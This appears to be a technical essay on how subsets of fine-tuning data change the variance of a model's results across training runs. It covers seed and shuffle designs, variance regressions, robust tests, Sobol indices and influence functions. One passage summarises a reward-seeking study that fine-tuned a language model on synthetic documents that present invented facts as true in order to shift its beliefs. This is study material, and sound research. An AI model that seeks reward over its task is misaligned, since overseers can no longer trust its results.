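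For mean effects, one run per random part is enough. For variance effects, one run leaves the seed's contribution mixed with any error in the regression, so each part needs at least two. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, examine the resulting trade-off between parts and seeds. Let σ_F² be the variance of the true average readout between parts and σ_ε² the variance between seeds on one part. With R seeds per part, the observed averages have variance

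σ_F² + σ_ε²/R.

More seeds reduce the second term but leave fewer parts for the same number of runs. The typical ratio of σ_ε² to σ_F² was 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. Vary and colleagues found that two seeds per part are enough to estimate σ_ε² and subtract its contribution, which reduced the number of runs needed by a factor of two to five. They treat the seed variance as a nuisance and average it over all the parts. A developer looking for variance effects would instead keep a separate estimate for each part and check whether it changes with the subsets present.

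### Redrawing the examples

The designs so far address the presence question. The sampling question is how much variance comes from the draw of examples. Answering it requires a pool larger than the training set and a new draw for each group of runs. Each draw needs several seeds to separate the effect of the examples from that of the seed. Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Assumptions of Active Learning for Translation Tasks with Few Samples*, fine-tuned translation models on ten redrawn datasets with ten shuffles of each. The order explained more of the variance in translation quality than the choice of examples did. Their datasets had only 100 to 500 examples, so the balance could differ in a larger project. To attribute sampling variance to a particular subset, the developer would redraw only that subset and hold the others fixed.

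In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a 20-billion-parameter language model, five times, each time redrawing the training documents from the same pool. These synthetic documents presented invented facts as true in order to change the model's beliefs. They described one authority that preferred list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, and another that preferred loops. Across the five runs, the share of answers using comprehensions ranged from 82% to 88% at an intermediate checkpoint and from 82% to 86% at the end.

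With 200 to 245 usable answers per run, binomial noise alone has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, and the scores of five identical models would typically span nearly 6 points. The observed ranges are no wider, so they are not clear evidence of variation from the training data or the seed. Some real variation may still exist, because the evaluation used a fixed set of 100 tasks and the binomial figure is therefore an overestimate of the noise.

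The redraws were also far from independent. The pool was only about 20% larger than each training set, so any two sets shared 81 to 84% of their documents. Højmark and colleagues therefore call the observed spread a lower bound. By standard sampling theory, if documents contribute roughly additively, drawing five-sixths of a pool produces only a sixth of the variance that drawing from a very large pool would. The experiment also covered a single setting and used an earlier training recipe than the rest of the paper.

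### Keeping the amount of training constant

Removing a subset also changes how long training lasts or what the remaining mixture looks like. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and a run makes three passes over it in batches of ten, which takes 3,000 steps. Without a subset of 2,000 examples, the developer has three options:

- Shrink the dataset and keep three passes. Training then takes only 2,400 steps, and a shorter run may have a different spread whatever data it lost.
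- Refill the gap with 2,000 neutral examples. The number of steps is unchanged, but the new examples may have seed-dependent effects of their own.
- Keep 3,000 steps by repeating the remaining data. The model then sees each remaining example 3.75 times on average instead of three, which may increase memorization.

Engstrom and colleagues used the last option in their comparisons, adjusting the number of passes so that every model trained on the same number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Højmark and colleagues also matched the number of tokens in their five redraws. They had found that changing the amount of training text changed the readout, but redrawing documents while keeping the amount fixed hardly affected it. The 24 document collections in their final recipe each have about 10.2 million tokens, and their sizes differ by fewer than 500 tokens.

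Adding data without this precaution can give an ambiguous result. *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 0.9-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity advisories, with older training data mixed in to preserve general ability. Raising the amount of older data nearly doubled the number of steps, and the model's general ability was the worst of all. Either the mixture or the longer training could be responsible.

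No single option isolates the effect of a subset's content, so more than one is worth trying on the most important subsets. An effect on variance that appears under all three options is unlikely to come from the number of training steps. If the effect appears only when the dataset shrinks, the number of steps is the more likely cause.

Every removal experiment also needs a control that removes the same amount of data at random. *LoRIF* shows why comparing with a model trained on the full dataset is not enough. Removing the quarter of the data ranked most helpful for a test passage raised the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on that passage by 13.1, and removing the least helpful quarter lowered it by 4.2. Both changes include the effect of training for fewer steps, but the difference of about 17 between them does not, because both groups of runs had the same number of steps.

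Removing training data at random may have very little effect. *Attributing Cohen's d* (2026) trained models to estimate age from health data and used the gap between estimated and actual age to distinguish patients from healthy people. For type 2 diabetes, the separation between the groups was 0.601 standard deviations with all the training data and 0.595 after random removal of half, averaged over ten seeds. The larger gains from removing data flagged by attribution therefore did not come from the smaller dataset. These figures are averages, however, and random removal could still increase the spread across seeds, since variance was especially large on small datasets in early fine-tuning experiments.

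When measuring effects on variance, all the runs in a control group must omit the same random examples. If each run omitted a different set, the differences between sets would add to the control group's variance, and the subset being tested would seem to contribute more variance than it does. A single random set may happen to include influential examples, so it is better to use several control groups, each omitting a different set.

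### Using the order that training already randomizes

The cheapest design requires no new runs. Training code normally shuffles the data at random, so a set of replicates is already a randomized experiment on timing. From the logs or the seeds, the developer can work out where each subset's examples fell in each run and fit a regression:

Y_r = a + Σ b_j T_jr + e_r.

Here Y_r is the readout of run r, T_jr is the average position of subset j's examples in that run, from 0 (start) to 1 (end), and e_r is the remainder. Because the shuffle is random, b_j estimates the average causal effect on the readout of placing subset j later in the run. The answer to the timing question is the variance that the positions explain. It can't be estimated from runs that all used the same order, as in the study whose shuffling routine ignored the seed.

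The order of training examples can affect a model's scores. Two of the cybersecurity runs in *Dual-Node NVIDIA DGX Spark over Tailscale* used the same examples for the same number of passes but in different orders, and their scores on facts from the training advisories differed by 13 points. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model with LoRA on two mixtures of mathematics and code, with 25 shuffles of each. At the highest learning rate, the standard deviation between shuffles was more than three times the average difference between the mixtures. A comparison based on one shuffle of each would have given the difference the wrong sign 44% of the time.

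Sweeney traces part of this effect to momentum, a feature of most optimizers that spreads each batch's influence over the following steps. A batch near the end of training has not had its full effect when the run stops. With a common momentum setting of 0.9, the last batch receives 10% of its full weight, the tenth from last 65% and the 44th from last 99%. This mechanism therefore depends on which examples fall in the last few dozen steps, which a subset's average position over the whole run measures poorly. A developer might instead measure the share of each subset that falls in the opening, middle and final parts of the run.

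If training makes several passes over the data, it may be worth counting the last one separately. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reported that data order affects a model's fairness immediately. To save compute, it proposed using the variation between passes of a single run in place of the variation between runs.

Each extra subset adds a variable to the regression, and a regression with many variables and few runs explains some variance by chance. If ten subsets make up the whole dataset, nine of their average positions can vary freely. With 20 runs, nine irrelevant variables would explain 47% of the variance on average. A developer can find the chance level by randomly reassigning the readouts to the runs many times and repeating the regression each time. Large subsets are also difficult to study because their average positions barely change between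 shuffles.

This method largely misses effects that depend on the whole order. For example, if the readout rises whenever examples from two subsets land in the same batch, anywhere in the run, neither subset's average position would predict the rise. Sweeney shows that for an optimizer without momentum or other memory, the main effect of reordering depends on which batches came before which, and average positions capture this only in part. The order effects they miss end up in e_r, along with the effects of initialization.

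### Reusing the same seeds with and without a subset

In a removal experiment, each run on the full data can have a partner that uses the same seed but lacks the subset. If partners tend to score alike, the differences between them are less noisy than differences between unrelated runs. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the formula for comparing two averages. With n seeds, standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, and a correlation of ρ between partners, the estimated difference has variance

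(σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀)/n.

If the two standard deviations are about equal, pairing runs with correlation ρ improves the estimate as much as multiplying the number of runs by 1/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 is therefore equivalent to doubling the runs, while a correlation of zero brings no gain and a negative correlation makes the estimate worse. In Sharma's test on an economic simulation with learned tax policies, the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

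Correlation between readouts helps less when estimating effects on variance. For normally distributed readouts, the correlation between the two sample variances is ρ² instead of ρ, so the multiplier becomes 1/(1 − ρ²). With ρ = 0.5, the benefit is equivalent to only a third more runs.

Using the same seed for both runs is not enough to make a useful pair, because a typical shuffling routine produces an unrelated order when the dataset has a different length. The two runs then share only their initial weights. *LoRIF* avoided this by shuffling the full dataset first and then deleting the chosen example from its batch, which left seven examples in that batch and every other batch unchanged. When it removed larger groups, it filtered them out of the original order without reshuffling the rest.

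Partner runs can diverge even when they are well matched. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, slightly changed the copy's weights and continued training both on identical batches. For an image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start led the two networks to different solutions, as shown by a loss barrier, which is a rise in training loss along the straight line between the two sets of final weights. The same small changes had much less effect when made after only 0.5% of training. Removing a subset is usually a much larger change, and in a shuffled run it would normally take effect within the first few batches, so partners trained from scratch will probably diverge.

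Pairing is better suited to fine-tuning than to training from scratch. Altıntaş and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones, though this depended on the task. For the language models BERT and OLMo, longer pretraining sometimes made fine-tuning less stable.

Paired runs whose weights diverge can still have similar readouts. Hardware differences changed the weights of Dufour and colleagues' image generators but produced only about 1% of the variance in scores, which implies a correlation of about 0.99 between runs that share every seed. That figure is a best case, because removing a subset disturbs training far more than the rounding errors from hardware differences do. A developer has to measure the correlation for the readout in question, but pairing requires no extra runs and loses little if the correlation is zero.

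Pairing also makes it possible to estimate τ, the subset's effect in each run, which unpaired runs do not allow. These estimates can show whether a subset raises the readout with some seeds and lowers it with others. But if training is unstable, removing almost anything would move the readout of individual runs up or down, so the developer should repeat the random-removal control with the same seeds. There is reason to attribute the changes to the subset's content only if removing it changes the readouts more than random removal does, or in a more consistent pattern.

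## Estimating each subset's effect on the variance from retrained models

After retraining, the developer has several replicates for each combination of subsets, or cell. For example, a factorial design with code and refusal examples has four cells: both subsets, code only, refusals only and neither. The variance within each cell measures how much the readout varies with the seed for that mixture, and comparing variances across cells gives each subset's effect on the variance.

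### One model for the mean and another for the variance

Industrial engineers face the same problem when a machine setting makes a product more consistent without changing its average. Their usual method, which Li, Akinlawon and Zhao (2025), in *Controlling IER and EER in replicated regular two-level factorial experiments*, examine in detail, fits two regressions to the same runs. It treats the readouts in cell c as normally distributed with mean μ_c and variance σ_c², where

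μ_c = α₀ + Σ α_l x_lc

log σ_c² = γ₀ + Σ γ_l x_lc.

Here x_lc is +1 if cell c contains subset l and −1 if it doesn't. Adding the subset raises x_lc from −1 to +1, which changes the mean by 2α_l and the natural logarithm of the variance by 2γ_l. It therefore multiplies the variance by exp(2γ_l). If γ_l is 0, the subset has no effect on the variance. If γ_l is 0.35, adding the subset doubles the variance, and if it is −0.35, adding the subset halves it.

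Taking the logarithm of the variance prevents the model from predicting a negative variance and gives every cell's estimate about the same precision. Without it, the cells with the highest variance would dominate the regression, because the sampling error of a variance estimate grows in proportion to the variance.

The drawback is that the model describes every effect as multiplying the variance. Loughin and Zhang (2019) note in *A Comparison of Location-Effect Identification Methods for Unreplicated Fractional Factorials* that other statisticians add variance effects instead. Addition is natural when a subset's effect is independent of everything else. In the earlier example, the subset whose effect changes sign with the seed adds 16 to the variance, which doubles a variance of 16 but would raise a variance of 64 by only a quarter. In a multiplicative model, the coefficient for such a subset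 is an average over different ratios.

To estimate γ_l, the developer computes the sample variance s_c² of the n replicates in each of the m cells and regresses log s_c² on the x's. In a balanced design this reduces to

γ̂_l = (1/m) Σ x_lc log s_c²,

which is half the difference between the average log variance with the subset and without it. Because each s_c² compares only runs on identical data, a mistake in the model for the mean cannot affect it. Designs with one run per cell lack this protection. They have to estimate variances from the residuals of the mean model, and Loughin and Zhang warn that a mean effect missing from that model can distort the estimated variance effects.

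The usual formula for the variance of γ̂_l, 2/(m(n − 1)), treats log s² as having variance 2/(n − 1), which is too small when each cell has few runs. In Li and colleagues' simulations, a test based on this formula gave false positives 12 to 13% of the time with three runs per cell and 7 to 8% with six, instead of the intended 5%. Their correction uses the exact variance of log s² for normal data, which amounts to multiplying the test's critical value by a factor a_n. The table shows the correction for several cell sizes. The row for two runs uses the same formula, but their simulations did not cover that case.

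| Runs per cell | Variance of log s², usual formula | Exact variance | a_n | Corrected 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.000 | 4.935 | 1.571 | 3.08 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.645 | 1.283 | 2.51 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.645 | 1.136 | 2.23 |
| 10 | 0.222 | 0.249 | 1.058 | 2.07 |

With the correction, the false positive rate in the simulations was close to 5% throughout.

Testing several subsets requires a further adjustment. With five subsets and five runs per cell, the critical value must rise from 2.2 to about 2.9 to keep the chance of any false positive at 5%. Li and colleagues illustrate both the corrected test and this adjustment with a golf experiment that had seven putts under each of 16 combinations of conditions. The usual test found four effects on the variance, and the corrected test found two. After they adjusted for testing 15 effects, only the length of the putt remained.

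The formula for γ̂_l can also be biased when cells have different numbers of runs. On average, log s² is lower than log σ², by about 0.58 with three runs and 0.12 with ten, so a cell with three runs would appear to have a variance about 37% lower than an equally variable cell with ten. The bias cancels when all cells have the same number of runs. *Magnitude and heterogeneity of brain structural abnormalities in 22q11.2 deletion syndrome*, which compares patients with healthy people, uses a simple correction that amounts to adding 1/(n − 1) to each log variance.

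Published training experiments rarely model the variance. Sengupta, for example, pooled the replicates from all 16 configurations into a single standard deviation of 0.0036. This assumes that every configuration has the same variance, and Sengupta points out that two seeds per configuration are too few to establish this. By the formula above, a component's effect would have been statistically significant only if it changed the estimated variance about ninefold.

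Language models provide some evidence that the assumption can fail when the data changes. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on pairs of mathematical skills and compared different training orders. The smallest difference between orders they could detect was 0.031 for a pair of skills fixed in advance and 0.144 for the pair that had shown the largest difference in their search. This threshold is proportional to the standard deviation between runs, so if both figures assume the same number of runs, the standard deviations differed by a factor of about 4.6. Part of the gap may arise because the second pair was chosen for its extreme result, but Chen and colleagues conclude from all six pairs that run-to-run variation depends on the data being compared.

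Unequal variances also complicate estimates of mean effects. If code examples triple the standard deviation, a formula from Loughin and Zhang gives a correlation of 0.8 between the chance error in the estimated mean effect of refusal examples and the chance error in the estimated interaction between refusals and code. When one estimate is too high by chance, the other probably is too, so the two findings do not support each other as independent findings would.

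### An example with code and refusal examples

Suppose a developer measures the share of harmful requests answered and finds these standard deviations between runs:

| | With refusal examples | Without refusal examples |
|---|---|---|
| With code examples | 6 points (log variance 3.58) | 3 points (log variance 2.20) |
| Without code examples | 3 points (log variance 2.20) | 3 points (log variance 2.20) |

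For code, the estimate is

γ̂ = (3.58 + 2.20 − 2.20 − 2.20)/4 ≈ 0.35.

The estimate for refusals is the same by symmetry. Since exp(2 × 0.35) is about 2, each subset doubles the variance on average. But code quadruples the variance when refusal examples are present and has no effect when they are absent, so the average describes neither setting. A separate interaction coefficient, covered in a later section, measures this dependence.

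With ten runs per cell, the corrected standard error of each coefficient is √(0.249/4), or 0.25. The 95% interval for the variance ratio is about 0.75 to 5.3, so 40 training runs would not rule out that code has no average effect on the variance.

Evaluation noise moves the ratios closer to 1. If it adds 4 to the variance in every cell, the variances due to training are 32 and 5, and code multiplies the variance by 6.4 when refusals are present, instead of by 4. Subtracting the noise variance before taking logarithms corrects this, unless a cell's estimate becomes zero or negative and so has no logarithm. In that case the developer has to test the models on more prompts or combine cells.

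Hidden differences between runs can produce a spurious variance effect. Suppose half the runs in one cell used an older version of the code examples that lowers the readout by 6 points. Mixing the two versions adds 9 to that cell's variance, even though the seed matters no more there than elsewhere. *Systematic discovery of gene-environment interactions underlying the human plasma proteome* warns of a similar problem in genetics, where a variant can appear to change a trait's variance because a neighboring variant changes the trait's mean.

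### When the readout is not bell-shaped

The test above relies on normally distributed readouts. Departures from normality affect tests of variances much more than tests of averages, because the precision of a sample variance depends on kurtosis, a measure of how often extreme values occur. Normal data has a kurtosis of 3. With a kurtosis of 5, the variance of log s² in large samples is about twice what the normal formula gives, so the test produces too many false positives.

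In *The robusTest package*, Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues (2022) compared tests for equal variances by simulating two groups with the same variance, one normal and the other skewed. The F-test and Bartlett's test, which both assume normality, wrongly reported a difference about 15% of the time. The test that Ammous and colleagues recommend computes each observation's squared deviation from its group average and compares the two groups' average squared deviations with Welch's test, which does not require the squared deviations to be equally variable in both groups. It wrongly reported a difference between 5 and 6% of the time. But the smallest simulation had 60 observations in total, so the result may not extend to cells with five runs.

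Levene's test, a more common choice, uses absolute deviations instead of squares. The modern version measures them from each cell's median readout and compares their averages between cells. *The Impact of Levene's Test of Equality of Variances* (Gastwirth, Gel and Miao, 2010) reviews evidence that the test is more robust with the median than with the mean. With ten or fewer runs per cell, though, the test often misses real differences. One cause is that with an odd number of runs, one deviation from the median is always zero. A simple remedy is to drop that zero or, when the number of runs is even, to merge the two smallest deviations into one.

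Levene's test compares average distances from the median, which can differ even when variances are equal. In the simulation by Ammous and colleagues, its error rate rose from 8% with 60 observations to almost 20% with 300. The test also gives less weight to rare failures than the variance does. Suppose most runs have a standard deviation of 3 points, and a subset makes one run in 20 score 40 points lower. The variance rises from 9 to about 85, but the average absolute deviation rises only from 2.4 to about 4.3. A developer using this test may therefore miss rare unsafe runs.

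Testing each subset's effect directly is better than first testing whether any of the cells differ. *Subgroup Inconsistency and the Dilution Effect in Levene's Test for Homoscedasticity* (Gurvich and Naumova, 2026) gives an example in which Levene's test found a difference between two groups (p = 0.03) but not among three (p = 0.10), because the added group had an intermediate spread. All three groups came from populations with the same variance, so the difference between the two groups was due to chance. The developer should therefore choose the comparisons before seeing the results.

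A permutation test doesn't assume any particular distribution. To test the effect of code in the example, the developer subtracts each cell's median from its readouts, then shuffles the deviations between the two cells that contain refusal examples and, separately, between the two that do not. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large an apparent variance effect arises by chance. Shuffling across all four cells would be wrong because refusals may have their own effect on the variance.

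The test is only approximate, since subtracting medians leaves the deviations slightly dependent, but Gastwirth and colleagues cite simulations in which a similar procedure performed well on non-normal data. The test also needs enough runs, because two cells of three runs have only 20 arrangements, so a two-sided p-value from that pair alone cannot fall below 10%. *A comparison of efficient permutation tests for unbalanced ANOVA* (2013) notes that the usual permutation tests assume equal variances, which makes them less suitable for testing mean effects when variances differ.

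If the runs form two clusters, the variance is the wrong quantity to model, since a subset that moves the share of runs in the upper cluster from 10% to 90% leaves the variance unchanged. For two-cluster results, Zhao and colleagues separated the share of successful runs from the scores among those runs. Both mostly improved smoothly as model size increased, even where the most common score jumped.

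A developer can apply the same split to data subsets. One regression models the log odds that a run lands in the upper cluster:

log(p/(1 − p)) = δ₀ + Σ δ_l x_l.

The model for log σ² then applies within each cluster. Suppose 10 of 20 runs with a subset fail and 2 of 20 fail without it. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions without assuming a large sample, gives a p-value of about 0.014. The boundary between the clusters needs to be clear from a gap in the plot or fixed in advance, because choosing it to maximize the difference would make the p-value too small.

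### Percentages and other bounded readouts

The variance of a percentage with average μ cannot exceed μ(100 − μ), which is 2,500 at an average of 50% but only 900 at 10% and 196 at 2%. A subset that moves the average from 50% towards zero will therefore tend to reduce the variance.

Pellett and Valbuena (2025), in *Disentangling dispersion from mean reveals true heterogeneity-diversity relationships*, found that this effect had misled ecologists. In data from Catalonia, the number of bird species appeared to rise and then fall as the land's elevation became more varied. The fall disappeared when Pellett and Valbuena used a measure of variation that does not depend on the average. For a readout with lower limit L and upper limit U, the measure is

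σ²/((μ − L)(U − μ)).

They proved that it is independent of the mean for beta distributions, a flexible family often used for proportions.

In the code-and-refusals example, the result depends heavily on the averages. If all four cells average 20%, the correction does not change the variance ratios. Suppose instead that the cell with both subsets averages 50% and the other three average 10%:

| Scale | Variance with both subsets | Variance in each other cell | Ratio |
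|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 36 | 9 | 4.0 |
| Variance divided by μ(100 − μ) | 0.0144 | 0.0100 | 1.4 |
| Log odds (approximate) | 0.058 | 0.111 | 0.5 |

The fourfold difference shrinks to a factor of 1.4 after the correction, and on the log-odds scale the cell with both subsets is the least variable. Log odds are a sensible choice if subsets tend to multiply the odds of a harmful answer by the same factor in every run, because such a subset doesn't change the variance on that scale. The coefficient of variation, which divides the standard deviation by the mean, is a poor substitute because it replaces one bias with another. Pellett and Valbuena show that it falls as the mean of a bounded quantity rises.

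The right scale depends on the purpose. A developer with a release limit in percentage points may care about the raw spread whatever its cause. To claim that a subset makes training less predictable, though, the developer should show that the effect persists on a transformed scale chosen in advance. Log odds magnify evaluation noise near 0% and 100%. With 500 prompts, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.09 in log odds at an average rate of 50%, and 0.45 at 1%. A run that answers no harmful requests has no finite log odds, and the usual remedy is to add half an answer to both the harmful and the harmless count.

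### Datasets redrawn for each run

For the sampling question, Sobol indices give two versions of a subset's share of the variance. Let X_j be the examples drawn for subset j, independently of the other draws and the seed. Then

first-order index = Var(E[Y|X_j]) / Var(Y)

total index = E[Var(Y | all draws except X_j, and the seed)] / Var(Y).

The first-order index is the share that the draw of subset j explains by itself. The total index also includes every interaction between that draw and the other draws or the seed. As *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (2012) explains, both are sums of variance components, which are the separate contributions of each source and each combination of sources. Suppose the components for a mixture of code and refusals are:

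| Source | Variance |
|---|---|
| Draw of code examples | 6 |
| Draw of refusal examples | 4 |
| Interaction of the two draws | 2 |
| Seed | 5 |
| Interaction of seed and code draw | 3 |
| Total | 20 |

The first-order index for code is 6/20, or 30%, and its total index is (6 + 2 + 3)/20, or 55%. The total indices for code, refusals and the seed sum to 125%, because each interaction counts towards every source involved. This also explains why *Pre-training under infinite compute* gives two shares of variance for data order. The 77% is an estimate of its total index, and the 14% is an estimate of its first-order index.

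Replicates separate the seed's contribution from that of the draw. Suppose a developer draws four datasets and trains two runs on each:

| Dataset | Readouts (%) | Average | Variance within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18, 22 | 20 | 8 |
| B | 25, 31 | 28 | 18 |
| C | 14, 20 | 17 | 18 |
| D | 21, 25 | 23 | 8 |

The variance within each pair of runs is half their squared difference. These variances average 13, which estimates the seed's contribution, including its interaction with the data. The variance of the dataset averages is 22, but this includes half the seed variance because each average is over two runs. So the draw's contribution is 22 − 13/2 = 15.5, or 54% of the total of 28.5. Eight runs are too few to be confident in the 54%, since the draw's contribution is not significantly different from zero in an F-test.

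If the developer redraws only the code examples, the components listed earlier imply a between-draw variance of 8 on average, of which 6 comes from the code draw and 2 from its interaction with the fixed refusal examples. This lies between the numerators of the two indices. Estimating the total index requires pairs of runs that share the seed and every other draw but have different code examples. Half the average squared difference within these pairs estimates the index's numerator, which is 11 here, plus any evaluation and hardware noise.

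The seed's share of the variance can be large even when the datasets differ. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) trained models to recognize people by their typing on five divisions of the data, with three seeds for each. Training randomness accounted for 58% of the variance between divisions for one model and 19% for another trained on the same data.

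Repeated tests of each finished model separate out evaluation noise in the same way. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 60 small game-playing agents and tested each one three more times, then subtracted variance estimates as in the example above and reported any negative result as zero. Evaluation noise made up 76% of the variance between seeds in a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned its task. Detecting a 10-point gap would take about a hundred pairs of runs with that verdict, but only about ten with the final success rate. A pass-or-fail safety verdict may have the same weakness, so the underlying score is usually the better measure.

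A Sobol index should not be mistaken for a variance effect. Zhu and Sudret (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis for stochastic simulators based on generalized lambda surrogate models*, give the example

Y = X₁ + X₂Z,

where all three variables are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Take X₁ and X₂ as properties of two subsets' draws and Z as the seed's influence. The first-order index of X₁ is 50% and that of X₂ is zero. Yet the variance between seeds on a given dataset is X₂², which depends entirely on X₂. The total index does not settle the matter either, because it is 50% for both.

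Fixing one seed and redrawing the data would not help, because the answer would depend on the seed. In this example, X₂ explains 20% of the variance when Z is 0.5 and 80% when Z is 2. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* (2020) suggests the more direct approach of treating the variance between seeds as an outcome. For fine-tuning, the developer would compute log s² for each redrawn dataset and regress it on properties of the draw, such as the share of refusals that mention code. Each dataset needs several runs with different seeds, since two runs give only a very rough estimate of the variance.

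## Estimating variance effects from gradients, without retraining for each subset

Removing 20 subsets one at a time, with ten seeds per dataset, takes 210 training runs, including ten on the full data. Gradient methods need only those ten. For each one, they estimate how the readout would have changed without a given subset. The developer then compares the spread of the adjusted readouts with the original spread, so the estimates have to capture how a subset's effect differs from run to run.

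### Influence functions

Training tries to minimize the average loss

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓₙ(θ),

where θ stands for the model's weights, N is the number of examples and ℓₙ is the loss (the prediction error) on example n. An influence function estimates how far the minimum would move if example k counted slightly less. To reduce its weight, subtract εℓₖ from L. Setting ε = 0 keeps the example in full, and ε = 1/N removes it. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

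∇L(θ) − ε∇ℓₖ(θ) = 0.

As ε rises from zero, θ has to move so that this equation stays true. Differentiating it with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives

H(dθ/dε) − ∇ℓₖ = 0, so dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇ℓₖ.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Without example k, the weights drift in the direction that raises the loss on it, and they drift further where the loss is flat. Multiplying by 1/N gives the predicted shift in the weights for full removal, and the gradient of the readout m converts this into a shift in the readout:

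I = (1/N) ∇m · H⁻¹∇ℓₖ.

For a subset, the developer adds up the gradients of its examples.

A model with one weight shows how accurate this is. Suppose the model fits ten values by least squares, so the best weight is their average. If the average is 5 and the developer removes a value of 14, the formula predicts a shift of (5 − 14)/10 = −0.9, but the average actually falls to 4, a shift of −1.0. The error grows with the amount of data removed. For a subset with 20% of the data, the formula gives only 80% of the true shift in this model. Second-order corrections for groups of examples address errors of this kind, and they belong with the topic of interactions between subsets.

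Language models add two practical problems. The first is the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a model with a million weights. Developers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and approximates its curvature using smaller matrices. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that earlier work applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters. The second problem is that the readout needs a gradient, and a count of harmful answers doesn't have a useful one. The developer has to substitute a smooth quantity, such as the average probability of a refusal, and check that it varies between runs in the same way as the original readout.

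The standard derivation works at any strict local minimum of the loss, although textbooks assume there is only one minimum. It predicts how that minimum moves, but a retraining run starts again and may end somewhere else. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reviews evidence that practical influence estimates can differ from the results of retraining and instead track a "proximal" response, that of a model that stays close to its current state.

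### Unrolled differentiation

Unrolled differentiation follows an example's effect through every training step. Let uₜ be the predicted difference, after t steps, between the weights of a run without example k and those of the actual run. It starts at zero. With step size η and batches of B examples, ordinary gradient descent gives

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ − ηHₜuₜ + (η/B)∇ℓₖ,

where Hₜ is the Hessian on the current batch and the last term applies only when that batch contains example k. In the actual run, each use of the example moved the weights by −(η/B)∇ℓₖ, so leaving it out adds the same amount back. The middle term describes how later training shrinks or enlarges the difference.

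Suppose a model has one weight and a step size of 0.1. If the curvature is 2, each later step multiplies the difference an example made to the weight by 0.8, leaving about 11% of it after ten steps. If the curvature is −2, each step multiplies the difference by 1.2, making it about six times as large after ten steps. The same example can therefore have different effects in two runs that used it at different times or passed through regions of different curvature. A variance effect requires this kind of dependence on the seed.

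The method doesn't require training to have converged, but it takes a lot of computation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues' version updates a separate vector u for each subset throughout training, along with a matching record for optimizers that have momentum. The memory needed doesn't grow with the length of training, but each vector requires roughly as much computation per step as training does, so 20 subsets can take about as much computation as retraining. Working backward from the readout gives the effects of all subsets in one pass, but it requires multiple checkpoints saved during training, as *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) notes of unrolling methods.

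### From one run to a distribution of runs

Distributional training data attribution treats each run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. The dataset determines the distribution, and the seed determines the draw. Mlodozeniec and colleagues define the distributional influence of an example or subset as a difference between two distributions of the readout, one with it and one without it. Let X be the readout of a run on the full data and Y the readout of a run without the subset. They give three versions:

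| Version | Definition | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | E(X) − E(Y) | A change in the average |
| Variance | Var(Y) − Var(X) | A change in the spread |
| Wasserstein | W₂(X, Y) | Any change in the distribution |

When both sides have the same number of runs, the developer can calculate the Wasserstein distance W₂ by sorting both sets of readouts, pairing them in order from lowest to highest, and taking the root mean square of the differences within pairs.

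To estimate any of these without retraining, the developer trains several runs on the full data, calculates the predicted shift I for each run and adds it to that run's readout m. The results serve as approximate readouts of runs without the subset. By the earlier formula for Var(Y₀ + τ), with m in place of Y₀ and I in place of τ, removing the subset changes the variance by

2 Cov(m, I) + Var(I).

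Suppose five runs have these results:

| Run | Readout m | Predicted shift I | Predicted readout without the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | +3 | 13 |
| 2 | 12 | +2 | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | +1 | 15 |
| 4 | 20 | −2 | 18 |
| 5 | 24 | −4 | 20 |

The shifts sum to zero, so the mean stays at 16. The sample variance of the readouts is 34, the variance of the shifts is 8.5, and their covariance is −17. The predicted change in variance is 2 × (−17) + 8.5 = −25.5, which reduces the variance from 34 to 8.5 and halves the standard deviation. The Wasserstein distance is about 2.6 points.

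This calculation depends on the size of the shifts as well as their order. If every shift in the table were twice as large, all five predicted readouts would equal 16 and the variance would fall to zero. If every shift were four times as large, the variance would be 34 again. A ranking of subsets by mean effect is much less sensitive to the size of the estimates, because multiplying every estimate by the same factor leaves the ranking unchanged.

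Approximate Hessians often produce scaling errors. Mlodozeniec and colleagues correct for them by multiplying sample vectors by the exact Hessian and then by the approximate inverse, which would return the original vectors if the approximation were exact. They choose the scaling factor that brings the results closest to the originals. The correction needs no retraining. It improved their scores for variance and Wasserstein influence only slightly, but without it the distributions predicted with EK-FAC did not look reasonable.

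Random errors in the shifts cause a different bias. If the errors are independent of everything else, their variance adds to the predicted variance after removal. In the example, errors with a variance of 8.5 would on average double the prediction from 8.5 to 17. So noisy influence estimates make removing a subset look less stabilizing than it is, and can make harmless subsets seem to keep the variance down.

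### Experiments with small networks

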